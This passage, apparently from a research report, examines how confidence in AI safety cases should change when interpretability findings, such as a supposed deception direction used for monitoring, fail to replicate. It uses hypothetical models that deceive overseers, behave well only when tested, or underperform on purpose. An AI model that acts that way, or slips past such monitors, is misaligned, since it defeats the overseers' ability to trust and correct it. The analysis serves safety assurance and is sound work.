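If the result is negative, the lower limit is 0. The formula gives only a lower limit because premises can be false together. If there are 100 equally likely possibilities and each of three premises is false in five of them, the argument fails in 15 when no two premises are ever false together, but in only five when all three are false in the same five.

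The derivation shows that only the product requires the premises to be independent, although Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both formulas. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) confirms that the sum of doubts requires no assumption about how the premises depend on one another.

With invented confidences of 0.95 in each premise, the results are:

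| Confidence in the premises | Product | Sum of doubts (lowest possible) | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.857 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 0.5, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.451 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

In the second row, a failed replication cuts confidence in one premise to 0.5. Confidence that all three premises hold is then between 0.40 and 0.50, however the premises depend on one another. The developer cannot make up the loss by gathering more evidence for the other two, because even if both were certain, confidence in all three would be only 0.50.

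In M's case, the premises are clearly not independent. If the direction really represents role-play, M can presumably deceive without activating it, so the second premise would probably fail along with the first. A reviewer who lowers the first premise's probability to 0.5 can leave the second at 0.95 only if that figure means "0.95, assuming the first premise is true". If all the later figures are conditional in this way, the product of 0.451 is exact.

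The 0.451 is confidence that the whole argument holds, and M might be honest even if the argument fails. If reviewers think there is a 90% chance that M is honest when at least one premise is false, their confidence in its honesty is

$$0.451 + 0.549 \times 0.9 \approx 0.945$$

The same calculation would have given 0.986 before the failed replication. The loss looks much smaller this way only because of the 90% figure, which comes from outside the argument. If the developer wants to rely on that figure, they would need to justify it separately.

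### Why seven components need 99.3% each

Real safety cases have far more than three premises. Barrett and colleagues tried both formulas on a small part of a published template for a safety case about cyberattacks. The main claim in this part is that the developer could detect a new kind of attack made possible by AI and take the model offline within seven days. Its three subclaims are that monitoring detects every such attack within a day, that the developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting one, and that the model goes offline within a day of the safety case's top claim becoming false. Four side claims bring the number of components to seven.

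Barrett and colleagues first gave the seven components illustrative confidences between 0.6 and 0.9. The product was about 0.17. The doubts added up to 1.5, so sum of doubts gave a lower limit of 0. They then calculated the confidence *p* that each component would need for an overall confidence of 95%, if all seven were equal. Solving *p*⁷ = 0.95 for the product gives 0.9927, and solving 7*p* − 6 = 0.95 for sum of doubts gives 0.9929. Each component therefore needs a confidence of about 99.3%. If each were at 95%, the product would be about 70%.

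The researchers think it would be extremely difficult to justify 99.3% confidence in any of these claims, because nobody understands frontier AI well. The fragment is also only a small part of the full argument, and even 95% confidence overall might be too low where the possible harm is severe. Interpretability findings seem unlikely to meet that standard, because estimates of how often a true finding would replicate on another model, or how often a tool would detect a hidden flaw, can easily be wrong by tens of percentage points.

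Barrett and colleagues warn that the result depends on the structure they assumed. Both formulas require every component to hold, so they do not apply where several arguments support the same claim and one could make up for another. The components are also not really independent, since the same team and budget may be responsible for monitoring, for updating the safety case and for shutting the model down. The calculated confidence may also fall when a developer improves the argument by replacing one vague step with four carefully justified ones, because each step adds its own doubt. Assessors using Assurance 2.0 can adjust the figures by hand to correct for this, but the adjustments are subjective.

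Bloomfield and Rushby originally proposed both formulas but no longer recommend either for general use. They show how much confidence in a conclusion depends on the argument's structure, using three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. Sum of doubts gives 0.55 and the product gives 0.612. But if each subclaim independently removes doubts about the same conclusion, as different methods of testing might, the confidence is 0.997.

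They still consider it correct to multiply the confidences when each subclaim presupposes the one before it. The example from Barrett and colleagues is such a case. Nobody can respond to an attack that the monitoring missed, and the confidence in each later step is conditional on the earlier ones having worked. Many arguments from interpretability have the same form. A developer must establish that a feature represents what its label describes before asking whether a monitor built on it catches every relevant case. For these arguments, the steep fall in confidence that multiplying produces is justified.

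### Two failures in Anthropic's sketch

The two main claims in Anthropic's sketch, C1.1 on monitoring and C1.2 on test-dependent behaviour, rest on partly separate evidence, so a failed replication could weaken one or both, depending on the finding.

Suppose first that the steering result fails. In M1.2, the developer steers features related to truth so that the model behaves as if it believed nobody was monitoring it. Anthropic warns that steering could produce unusual activations that make the model notice something odd or behave abnormally. If either happens, the experiment no longer shows how an unsuspecting model would act. Steering that disrupts the model generally could also hide the problem the developer was looking for. If a model had been deliberately underperforming, steering might stop it from doing so but impair its abilities by about the same amount, so its score would stay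 about the same.

C1.2 then becomes unsupported. The capability test scores are still correct, and the model still declined every planted opportunity to misbehave, but the developer can no longer rule out that the model was reacting to the test. C1.1 is still supported, because the evidence for the monitor comes from other experiments. A complete safety case needs both claims, so its top claim becomes unsupported even though the monitor may work as intended.

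This separation is less complete than the numbering suggests. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard form for recording defeaters, notes that one defeater can affect several parts of an argument and trigger other defeaters elsewhere, revealing dependencies that nobody had noticed. The sketch has at least one such dependency. The developer assumes that the model cannot learn by itself to keep its suspicious features inactive, reasoning that this would take abilities far beyond what is plausible. But that judgement depends on knowing roughly how capable the model is, and without C1.2 the developer cannot rule out that the model has hidden some of its abilities. Losing the steering result therefore slightly weakens C1.1, through a dependency that the sketch does not mark.

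The failure would do more damage if it cast doubt on steering in general, not only on the truth features. The developer also steers the model towards misbehaviour to find suspicious features, and switches features off to check that they help cause the model organisms' misbehaviour. If steering were unreliable, the developer could still search for features with the automatic labels and prompting it already uses. It would also still know that the features were active whenever a model organism misbehaved, which matters most for a monitor, but it would no longer know whether the misbehaviour depended on them.

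Now suppose that the steering result stands but the developer loses trust in the model organisms. One reason to do so is that Szablewski and colleagues found that models with nearly the same behaviour could be much harder or easier to diagnose depending on how researchers had trained them. This is an undercutting defeater because the detectors did catch the developer's model organisms, but that success may be little evidence that they would catch misalignment that arises in another way.

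V1.1 and V1.4 both depend on the model organisms. V1.1 tests whether the chosen features respond to dangerous reasoning, so without it C1.1 loses its main support. Anthropic describes V1.4, the contest between the red and blue teams, as the final backstop for the whole case. A developer who lost only V1.1 could still cite V1.4 as evidence, but doubt about the model organisms removes both. C1.2 also becomes doubtful, because V1.4 was the only check on the complete procedure, including the defence against test-dependent behaviour.

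V1.2, which estimates how much data a dictionary needs to capture a rare feature, is less affected. It uses planted backdoors rather than complete model organisms, but it also assumes something about how planted flaws compare with natural ones. V1.3 tests the truth features directly and does not need model organisms.

The product formula would give the wrong confidence after this loss. Suppose V1.1 and V1.4 are both necessary, and each is reliable exactly when the model organisms are realistic. If confidence in their realism falls from 0.95 to 0.5, confidence in both validations together falls to 0.5, because they succeed or fail together. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 would give 0.25, which counts the same doubt twice. If either validation were enough by itself, treating them as independent would make the result too high instead.

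### How later methods inherit a finding

A failure can also spread from one study to the next, most directly through a benchmark. Researchers often judge a new method by whether it recovers a mechanism that earlier work described, so an error in that description distorts the new method's score. In the tiny transformer that Miller and colleagues examined, an error in the reference circuit made three discovery methods look worse than they were.

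An error in the reference can also make a bad method look good. For example, Goodfire's circuit tracing largely recovered a previously reported mechanism in GPT-2 small. If that mechanism turned out to be wrong, the agreement would count against the new tool. A paper that reports such a success therefore relies on the earlier finding, even if it uses the finding for nothing else.

Researchers also reuse one another's materials, as the Kimi-K2.5 researchers did with Anthropic's contrastive strategies. This is less risky when the later team validates the materials again. The Kimi-K2.5 results would still hold if Anthropic's original experiment failed to replicate, because the researchers measured the effects themselves.

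A reviewer can tell these cases apart by asking whether the later study would still have obtained its result if the earlier finding had been false. Jørgensen and Hansen, for example, selected and labelled SAE features themselves instead of accepting the labels on Neuronpedia, so their steering results do not depend on those labels. If a team downloads a feature labelled "deception" and reports how often it is active, its result says something about deception only if the label is correct.

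### Citations after a failed replication

None of this helps if people don't hear about the failure. The best evidence on how quickly the news spreads comes from psychology and economics. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared citations of papers from leading psychology, economics and general science journals that large replication projects had tested. Papers that failed to replicate were cited more often than those that replicated. The gap did not change after the failures became public, and only 12% of the later citations of a failed finding acknowledged the failure. They suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence for more interesting results, which would also help explain why such papers attract more citations.

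*Citation patterns following a strongly contradictory replication result* (Hardwicke et al., 2021) examines four prominent psychological findings, each strongly contradicted by a multi-laboratory replication. After the replications, favourable citations of the original studies declined only slightly, and unfavourable ones rose slightly. Most articles that cited an original study did not cite the replication. Of those that cited both and still treated the original favourably, about half explicitly defended it.

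A citation is a crude measure of reliance. An author may mention a famous study in an introduction without needing it to be true, and someone who knows about a failed replication may have good reasons to reject the replication, as Wu and colleagues did when they defended their method against Makelov and colleagues. Interpretability is also a younger and faster field, where a rebuttal can appear online within months. Corrections might therefore spread faster, but more studies could also have built on a finding by the time it fails.

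If the pattern in psychology carries over to interpretability, most papers that cite a failed finding will not mention the failure, and a safety team that learns about the finding from those papers could adopt it as a premise years later. Assurance 2.0 cannot prevent this, because a defeater, such as a failed replication, has no effect on a safety case until someone attaches it to the claim it defeats.

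## Measuring how much a conclusion relies on one finding

Few safety teams have the resources to replicate every study behind a safety case, so they need to know which findings the conclusion relies on most. The quickest check requires only a diagram of the argument. More demanding methods require a probability for every premise and an account of how the premises depend on one another.

Suppose the developer of M trains it until it stops giving misleading answers. The developer now claims that M does not deceive the people who oversee it. Call this claim *T*. It has two argument legs, meaning separate lines of support, and the developer considers either one enough:

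- **Monitoring leg:** A direction in M's activations represents deception (finding *F*), and a monitor for that direction raised no alerts in a long trial.
- **Behavioural leg:** M answered 2,000 prompts honestly. The developer picked these from a larger pool, keeping the ones that had made the direction most active in the earlier, misleading version of M, because they should tempt M most.

### Deleting the finding

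In a deletion test, a reviewer removes the finding *F*, then every claim that lacks adequate support without it, working upwards to check whether the conclusion *T* is still supported. In this example, the monitoring argument is removed, but the behavioural argument still supports *T*.

That answer is too generous, because the behavioural tests also depend on *F*. The developer's diagram probably omits this link because the choice of prompts looks like a detail of method. If the direction really represents role-play, the developer picked 2,000 prompts that tempt M to play a character, and M's honest answers are weak evidence about other kinds of lie. Before crossing anything out, a reviewer therefore has to check how the developer produced each piece of evidence and look for links in the choice of data, the labels, the thresholds and the tools.

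Even with the missing link added, the deletion test gives only a yes or no answer. It can't show that the behavioural part of the argument is weaker without *F* but still has some value. The test is nevertheless the right place to start, because it needs no numbers and nobody can dispute its inputs. If *T* loses all its support when *F* is deleted, the developer already knows that *F* needs to be replicated.

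### Premises that can defeat the claim together

Engineers who study how a power station or an aircraft might fail list its cut sets, which are groups of failures that together cause the system to fail. A cut set is minimal if the system would survive any smaller subset of those failures. In a safety argument, the failures are false premises.

Let *O* stand for the other premises of the monitoring leg, such as the premise that the monitor was running throughout the trial. Let *B* stand for the claim that the behavioural tests were good enough to support *T* on their own. The case for *T* fails only when both legs fail, so its minimal cut sets are {*F*, *B*} and {*O*, *B*}. The set {*F*, *O*, *B*} is also a cut set, but it is not minimal because it contains the other two.

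The list of minimal cut sets is mainly useful for finding single points of failure, which are sets with only one member. If the behavioural leg could not work without *F*, the minimal cut sets would be {*F*} and {*O*, *B*}. The developer's argument would then fail if *F* were lost, even though it has two legs.

The list of minimal cut sets is less useful for an argument with only one line of support. In the seven-component fragment that Barrett and colleagues analysed, the conclusion needs every component, so each one is a minimal cut set by itself and the list cannot be used to rank them.

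Another limit is that the size of a set doesn't reflect how likely its premises are to be false together. In M's case, {*F*, *B*} and {*O*, *B*} are the same size, but *B* is much more likely to be false if *F* is false, which makes {*F*, *B*} the greater danger. To see how much greater, the developer has to assign probabilities to the premises.

### Three importance measures

The numbers here are invented. *F* has a probability of 0.9 and *O* has a probability of 0.95. *B* has a probability of 0.9 if *F* is true and 0.5 if *F* is false. To keep the arithmetic simple, *T* counts as false whenever both legs fail, although M might still be honest in that case.

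If *F* is true, both legs fail with a probability of 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005, which leaves *T* at 0.995. If *F* is false, the monitoring leg is gone and *T* has only the behavioural leg's 0.5. Weighting the two cases gives

$$P(T) = 0.9 \times 0.995 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.9455$$

Reliability engineering offers several measures of how much this figure depends on *F*. Birnbaum importance is the difference between the two cases:

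$$P(T \mid F) - P(T \mid \text{not } F) = 0.995 - 0.5 = 0.495$$

Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the doubt about *T* grows if *F* turns out to be false:

$$\frac{P(\text{not } T \mid \text{not } F)}{P(\text{not } T)} = \frac{0.5}{0.0545} \approx 9.2$$

Fussell–Vesely importance is the share of the doubt about *T* that would disappear if *F* were certain:

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{not } T \mid F)}{P(\text{not } T)} = 1 - \frac{0.005}{0.0545} \approx 0.91$$

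They answer different practical questions. A developer deciding whether to spend money on confirming *F* should look at the Fussell–Vesely figure, which is very high here. Someone worried about the damage from a failed replication should look at risk achievement worth. Birnbaum importance is the most convenient for further calculation because it doesn't depend on how probable *F* is. It turns any change in confidence in *F* into a change in confidence in *T*:

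$$P(T) = 0.5 + 0.495 \times P(F)$$

If the developer's policy requires *T* to have a probability of at least 0.9, then the probability of *F* must be at least 0.4/0.495, or about 0.81. Whether a failed replication on another model lowers it below 0.81 depends on how likely a true finding was to replicate there. Under the assumptions of the earlier Bayesian example, if a true finding had an 80% chance of replicating, the failure lowers the probability of *F* from 0.9 to 0.67 and that of *T* to 0.83. If the chance was only 50%, the probability of *F* falls to 0.83 and that of *T* to 0.91, which still meets the policy's requirement.

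All three measures compare the present situation with one in which *F* is known to be true or false, but most failed replications only remove a reason to believe *F*. Suppose the developer would have given *F* a probability of 0.3 without the steering study. Withdrawing the study then lowers *T* to about 0.65, not to the 0.5 it would be if *F* were known to be false. The reliance of *T* on the study is therefore about 0.30, the Birnbaum importance of *F* multiplied by the 0.6 drop in the probability of *F*.

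### What an assumption of independence hides

A developer who overlooked the choice of prompts would treat the two legs as independent. The monitoring leg has a probability of 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. The behavioural leg has an overall probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.86. If they failed independently, the result would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.855)(1 - 0.86) \approx 0.980$$

Assuming independence makes the doubt about *T* appear to be 0.020, when it is really 0.0545, about 2.7 times as large. It also hides how much more *F* matters than *O*. Under independence, the Birnbaum importance would be 0.133 for *F* and 0.126 for *O*, so the developer would see no particular reason to replicate *F* first. The correct figures are 0.495 for *F* and 0.09 for *O*.

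Bloomfield and Rushby give limits on the combined confidence from two legs when nobody knows how the legs are related. It is at least the confidence in the stronger leg and at most the sum of the two, capped at 1. For two legs at 49% each, assuming independence gives 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. For M, the limits are 0.86 and 1. A developer who can't show how the legs are related should claim only 0.86, so the second leg adds almost nothing to the confidence the developer can claim.

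Their own way of allowing for doubts about independence is even harsher, and seems wrong. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. Combining them as independent gives 99.5%. They then multiply by 90%, their confidence that the methods are independent and sufficiently different, and get 89.5%. That is less than testing alone provided, so a developer could raise the score by leaving out the automated analysis. If the methods overlap, testing still gives 95% confidence, so weighting the two possibilities gives at least 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

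### Shared causes in a Bayesian network

When several premises share several causes, the cases are hard to track by hand. A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each uncertain claim and an arrow wherever one claim directly affects the probability of another. Each node has a table listing its claim's probability for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Software can then calculate how learning whether one claim is true affects the probabilities of the others.

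M's network, which was used to calculate 0.9455, has arrows from *F* to both legs and from both legs to *T*. In this network, evidence about a leg can also change the probability of the finding. If an outside team shows that the behavioural tests were inadequate, it becomes more likely that the developer chose the prompts badly because *F* was false, so the probability of *F* falls from 0.9 to 0.64 and that of *T* falls to 0.61. If the developer instead loses the test transcripts in a disk failure, the probability of *F* stays at 0.9 and that of *T* falls only to 0.855. A deletion test would treat the two cases alike, because the argument loses the same leg in both.

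Bloomfield and Rushby work through a similar network for software testing. Programmers write a system from a specification, and the test oracle, which determines whether each output is correct, comes from the same specification. An error in the specification can make both the system and the oracle wrong, so the tests may still pass. A sparse autoencoder that supplies both the monitor's feature and the features for choosing test prompts would play the specification's role in a safety case for M.

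In Bloomfield and Rushby's network, an incorrect system passes its tests 33% of the time, or 13% if the team first checks that the specification is easy to test. The printed inputs cannot produce those rates, because they give an incorrect system at most a 30% chance of passing. Recalculating with them gives about 14% and 8%. Changing one entry from 30% to 86% reproduces the published rates exactly, so there is probably a slip in the table or in the model. Bloomfield and Rushby say that they plucked their numbers "from the air" and that the relationships matter more than the values. Here the relationship held even though the rates differed by about a factor of two, since checking the specification prevents around half of the wrong acceptances in both versions.

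They also warn that nobody can derive such a network automatically from a safety argument, because the argument leaves out the dependencies the network is meant to show. They recommend simpler formulas for most steps and a network only where the subclaims depend on one another in complicated ways. Drawing the arrows is probably worthwhile even for a team that never fills in the tables. Drawing them would have required M's developer to ask what the choice of test prompts depended on.

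### Does the ranking survive different inputs?

Nobody measured the 0.5 that M's behavioural leg has without *F*, and another reviewer might have written 0.2 or 0.8. Before acting on a ranking, a developer should change the inputs and see whether it holds. Here are the Birnbaum importances with one input changed at a time:

| Inputs | *F* | *O* | *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.495 | 0.090 | 0.389 |
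| *B* has 0.2 if *F* is false | 0.795 | 0.090 | 0.497 |
| *B* has 0.8 if *F* is false | 0.195 | 0.090 | 0.223 |
| *B* has 0.6 if *F* is true | 0.480 | 0.360 | 0.166 |
| *F* has 0.7 | 0.495 | 0.070 | 0.698 |

*F* matters more than *O* in every row, so the developer can be fairly sure that replicating the finding should come before rechecking the monitor's logs. The comparison between *F* and *B* is much less certain, because *B* matters more in two of the five rows. Changing one input at a time may also miss combinations that reverse the order. A more thorough check would repeatedly draw all the inputs at random from plausible ranges and count how often each premise ranks first.

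The ranking can also depend on the choice of measure. With the original values, *F* ranks above *B* by Birnbaum importance and by risk achievement worth (9.2 against 7.1). But *B* ranks first by Fussell–Vesely importance, with a value of 1, because the case cannot fail while the behavioural leg holds. This disagreement is not a problem as long as the developer knows which question they are asking.

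None of these measures accounts for a premise that nobody wrote down. Suppose M can tell when it is being tested and behaves well only then, which would defeat both legs. If the chance of this is 10%, independently of everything else, *T* falls from 0.9455 to 0.851. The missing premise, that M does not do this, has a Birnbaum importance of 0.9455, more than twice that of *F*. Even if *F* were certain, *T* would then be 0.8955, just short of the required 0.9. Even a perfect ranking of the listed premises would therefore have led the developer to replicate *F* when testing the missing premise mattered more.

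### How far to trust the numbers

Safety engineers have argued about such calculations for decades. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve methods for NASA, five of them based on Bayesian networks. Inventors usually demonstrated their method on one example where it gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway looked for examples with implausible answers, often by altering the inventors' own example, and found them for nine of the twelve methods. They concluded that these methods need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system should enter service.

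Practitioners seem to agree. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, and only one had a positive view. That person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could supply useful probabilities for them.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their newer method is not vulnerable to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. But a method can avoid every known counterexample and still give unreliable answers, and they don't report a trial in which calculated confidence predicted how systems later performed. They apply their numbers only after an argument has passed a logical review, and mainly to compare parts of it. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides about a software tool for their approach, states that assessors should use the calculated doubt to keep track of the weak and strong parts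 of an argument and to compare one argument with another, not to make overall decisions.

On this view, the developer of M can tell a regulator that *F* matters several times as much as the monitoring leg's other premises and that the legs are less independent than they look, but should not claim that M is honest with a probability of 0.9455. The limit of 0.81 for *F* is also harder to defend, because it is an absolute number that changes whenever somebody revises an input. If the behavioural leg's probability without *F* were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the limit would rise to about 0.88.

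Comparisons can also go wrong if the formula behind them is poor. Barrett and colleagues propose a score for deciding which defeater to investigate first. It adds the probability that the defeater is correct to the gain in top-level confidence from refuting it, then divides by the effort required. They apply it to two doubts about the fragment on cyberattacks:

| Doubt | Probability that it is correct | Confidence in the main claim if refuted | Effort | Score |
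|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attacks can go undetected for weeks | 0.75 | 0.17 → 0.25 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Managers may not follow the shutdown protocol under pressure | 0.65 | 0.17 → 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

Without the gains of 0.08 and 0.03, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81, in the same order. Because the formula adds the two quantities, a doubt that is likely to be correct but wouldn't affect the conclusion can outrank a less likely one that would overturn it. Barrett and colleagues allow teams to weight the terms differently and advise them to test how sensitive the scores are to the weights. Multiplying the probability by the effect on the conclusion would be a simpler fix.

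### Asking a panel of language models

Someone still has to estimate the probabilities. High-risk industries often use the Delphi method, which originated at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Experts make independent estimates and write down their reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates over several rounds. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, which is a long time if a developer releases a new model every few months.

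Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They assigned 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, to 50 simulated experts. In each round, every expert read the question and a summary of earlier answers, then gave a probability. The procedure stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted toward experts whose answers had changed least between rounds.

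They validated the procedure on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended and resolved by the time of the study. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of the Metaculus forecasters and better calibrated on these questions. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The calibration result is weaker than it sounds, because someone who gives every question the same probability can be perfectly calibrated and know nothing about any of them. The panel also tended to disagree more on the questions it got wrong, although this fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.053).

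The researchers then asked the panel about eight possible defeaters in the safety case on cyberattacks. Seven received probabilities between 62% and 73%. The eighth, that models might scheme and resist the further training that evaluators use to bring out their abilities, received 19%. Ten repetitions of the procedure gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points. Barrett and colleagues value this reproducibility, which lets a reviewer check that nobody invented the figures. Reproducibility doesn't make the figures accurate, though, because 50 copies of one model can share the same mistake every time. The seven estimates within 11 points of each other also wouldn't help a developer much in choosing what to investigate first.

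Lorenz and Fritz (2026) provide better evidence in *Scalable Delphi*. They used panels of five simulated experts and newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The panels predicted an AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark using other agents' scores. On three benchmarks, those two models had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents' scores.

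They also tested whether the estimates depended on the evidence. When they hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation between predictions and real scores was negative on two of the three benchmarks. With the names restored, it was 0.97 and 0.92. This shows that the panels were using what they knew about the agents as well as the pattern of the numbers.

Comparisons with human experts were encouraging but harder to interpret. In one earlier study, two human panels estimated how much a language model would help someone develop malware, and their answers differed by 16.6 points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel came within 5 points of one of them, but this doesn't show that its estimate is right, because the human panels disagreed so much with each other.

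The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. The ranges they gave contained the true benchmark score in only 39% to 80% of cases. Discussion made the experts agree more but did not resolve the larger source of disagreement, the choice of model. In one study, experts with different roles but the same underlying model differed by 2.4 points at first and by 0.5 after seeing the summary. Experts with the same role but different models still differed by 4.4 points. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and by the disagreement between models. By that standard, the GPT-4o-mini panel's small standard deviations are very little help in judging how uncertain its estimates are.

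A developer can get estimates from both people and models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes using a human Delphi study alongside a simulated one to estimate how much language models add to a risk. The human experts follow a four-step procedure designed to reduce overconfidence. If the two panels disagree about a premise, the developer knows to examine the estimate for that premise more closely.

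Lorenz and Fritz's method of hiding evidence could also measure reliance directly. M's developer could give one panel of models the complete safety case and another the same case without the steering study, then compare their probabilities for *T*. This would require no formula for combining the legs, and the panels' written reasons might reveal a dependency missing from the diagram. Each panel should include several models but not M, because a deceptive M would have a reason to give misleading estimates.

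Neither validation involved interpretability findings, where the right answer is usually unknown. Researchers can check a panel's guess at a benchmark score against the existing score, but they can't look up whether a direction in M represents deception. The closest available test would be to have panels predict replication results in advance, then score the predictions. Until someone does this, a panel's probability for *F* is best treated as one more input to vary.

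## Repairing a safety argument after a finding fails

Suppose customers already use M every day when another team repeats the steering study on the earlier version that gave misleading answers. Subtracting the supposed deception direction lowers the rate of misleading answers from 40% to 10%, as before. But the team also tries 50 contrastive vectors of the same length, made from pairs of texts that have nothing to do with deception, and these lower the rate to 12% on average. The drop is no longer evidence that the direction represents deception. The developer now has a monitor of unknown value and a behavioural test whose prompts depended on the same direction.

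### Working out what failed

The developer should first mark the claim about the direction as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it. Here that means both legs of the argument and the top claim that M does not deceive its overseers. The developer can do this before anyone decides who is right, so that other teams know not to build on the claim in the meantime.

A written record of the doubt will save work later. *Defeater Cards* draws on 46 papers to list 16 things such a record should contain, including who raised the doubt and how, which version of the system it concerns, what risk remains after any fix, and what event should prompt another review. The record should also keep rejected arguments. If M's developer replies that 10% is still better than 12%, and reviewers explain why that is not enough, recording the exchange will spare their successors from repeating it. The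 researchers have applied the format to two case studies but have not yet tested it with users.

The developer then has to find out which part of the finding failed, because that determines which claims are in trouble:

| Result of the repeat | What failed | Claims in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The original code no longer produces the drop | The measurement | Everything that relies on the 10% |
| The drop returns, but unrelated vectors cause a similar one | The interpretation | Everything that relies on the direction representing deception |
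| The finding holds in M but not in another model, N | Transfer to N | Claims about N or about models in general |
| The finding holds in the old M, but the direction is inactive when the current M lies | Transfer to the current version | Everything that relies on the monitor's silence |

If the failure occurred only in N, the developer should repeat the study on M before changing anything else. The steering study needs the earlier version of M, which the developer should have kept, because the deployed version no longer gives misleading answers and so has no 40% rate to reduce. To test the deployed version, researchers could instruct it to lie about facts it knows and check whether the direction becomes active. Activation would be only limited evidence that the monitor detects deception, since lies told on instruction may differ from lies M would tell without it. If the direction stays inactive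 through 50 such lies, the monitor misses at least one kind of deception.

### Replace, weaken, restrict or withdraw

It may be easier to replace the evidence than to rescue the finding. In the earlier calculation, the developer's policy required a probability of at least 0.9 that M does not deceive, and withdrawing the steering study cut it to about 0.65. Suppose the developer now draws 2,000 new prompts at random from the whole pool, without using the direction, and M answers them honestly. If reviewers give these tests a 0.9 probability of being good enough, whatever the direction represents, the probability that M does not deceive becomes

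$$0.3 \times 0.995 + 0.7 \times 0.9 \approx 0.93$$

The 0.3 is the remaining probability that the direction represents deception. The case meets the policy again even though the finding is still in doubt. But the 0.9 may be too high, because random prompts probably elicit deception from M less often than carefully chosen ones.

The developer can also make a weaker claim. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that the probability of harm above a stated size is below a stated percentage, which is easier to support. For M, "does not deceive its overseers" might become "rarely misleads users when playing a character". Someone then has to check whether the weaker claim still justifies the release. Rewording lower-level claims does not repair the argument if the top-level claim stays the same.

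A third option is to restrict the deployment to what the remaining evidence supports. M could keep answering questions whose answers users can check, but lose access to tasks where a lie could do serious damage before anyone noticed. Restrictions take effect quickly, so they are also useful during an investigation. In Barrett and colleagues' example about cyberattacks, possible remedies include reducing the system's ability to cause new kinds of attack and then evaluating it again, or having an independent authority oversee shutdown decisions.

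If none of this restores enough confidence by a fixed date, the developer has to withdraw the safety case, which should normally mean taking M out of use. Without a fixed date, the developer could keep the claim under investigation for as long as M makes money.

### Which doubt to investigate first

A failed study usually raises several doubts at once, and the order of investigation matters more when the system is already in use. Barrett and colleagues rank doubts in three steps. They begin with any doubt that threatens the logic of the argument, such as a faulty reasoning step. Next come doubts that would require the widest changes to the system or the argument if confirmed, because those changes could make work on smaller doubts worthless. Only then do they apply the score described earlier, which adds the probability that a doubt is correct (*P*) to the gain in confidence from refuting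 it (*I*) and divides by the effort (*E*). The weights that a team gives these terms can decide the result, as two invented doubts about M show:

| Doubt | *P* | *I* | *E* | Score, equal weights | Score, impact weighted tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor was off for an hour during the trial | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 4.55 | 5.0 |
| The direction does not represent deception | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 7.0 |

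With equal weights, a trivial outage ranks well above the doubt that could invalidate the whole argument. The earlier steps would prevent this mistake. Losing the direction would force the developer to rebuild both legs, so the team would investigate that doubt before scoring anything. The score is therefore safest for ranking minor doubts.

The scheme also assumes that the doubts are independent. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that one evaluation may settle two doubts, or that confirming one doubt may lead to a change that makes another irrelevant. For M, a single set of known lies would test both whether the direction is active during deception and whether the monitor's alert threshold is low enough. A team that scored these doubts separately would count the effort twice and might put off an experiment that was worth the effort.

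### Safety cases that change with the evidence

Repairs go faster if the developer has planned for them. Safety engineers have developed dynamic safety cases, which they update while a system is in use. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) traces the idea to Denney and colleagues. The paper's newer method uses counts of events during operation to update probabilities in the safety case, then propagates the changes through the rest of the case.

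M's monitor could have a simple version of this. Suppose it caught 19 of 20 known lies before release. The developer keeps planting known lies, and after an update to M the monitor catches only 12 of the next 20. Adding the new counts to the old ones gives an estimated detection rate of

$$\frac{19 + 12}{20 + 20} = 0.775$$

This is too favourable, because the 19 successes came from a version of M that nobody uses any more. On the current version, the monitor caught 60%. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) addresses this problem by requiring timestamps on evidence, automatic links to earlier versions, and performance indicators for individual claims. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes how engineers can record in advance how much work it would take to renew the evidence for each claim. When a change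 puts claims in doubt, they use these estimates, and how critical each claim is to safety, to decide which evidence to renew first.

Most of these methods respond to changes in the system or data from it. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, treats evidence from the road as the main reason to revise a safety argument, though it also mentions new standards, laws and best practices. A failed replication of an interpretability study would not appear in M's operating data. The monitor would still raise no alerts, as it would if it worked and M were honest. The developer should therefore assign a named person to follow the research and link each failed replication to the claims it affects.

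### Evidence that fails for different reasons

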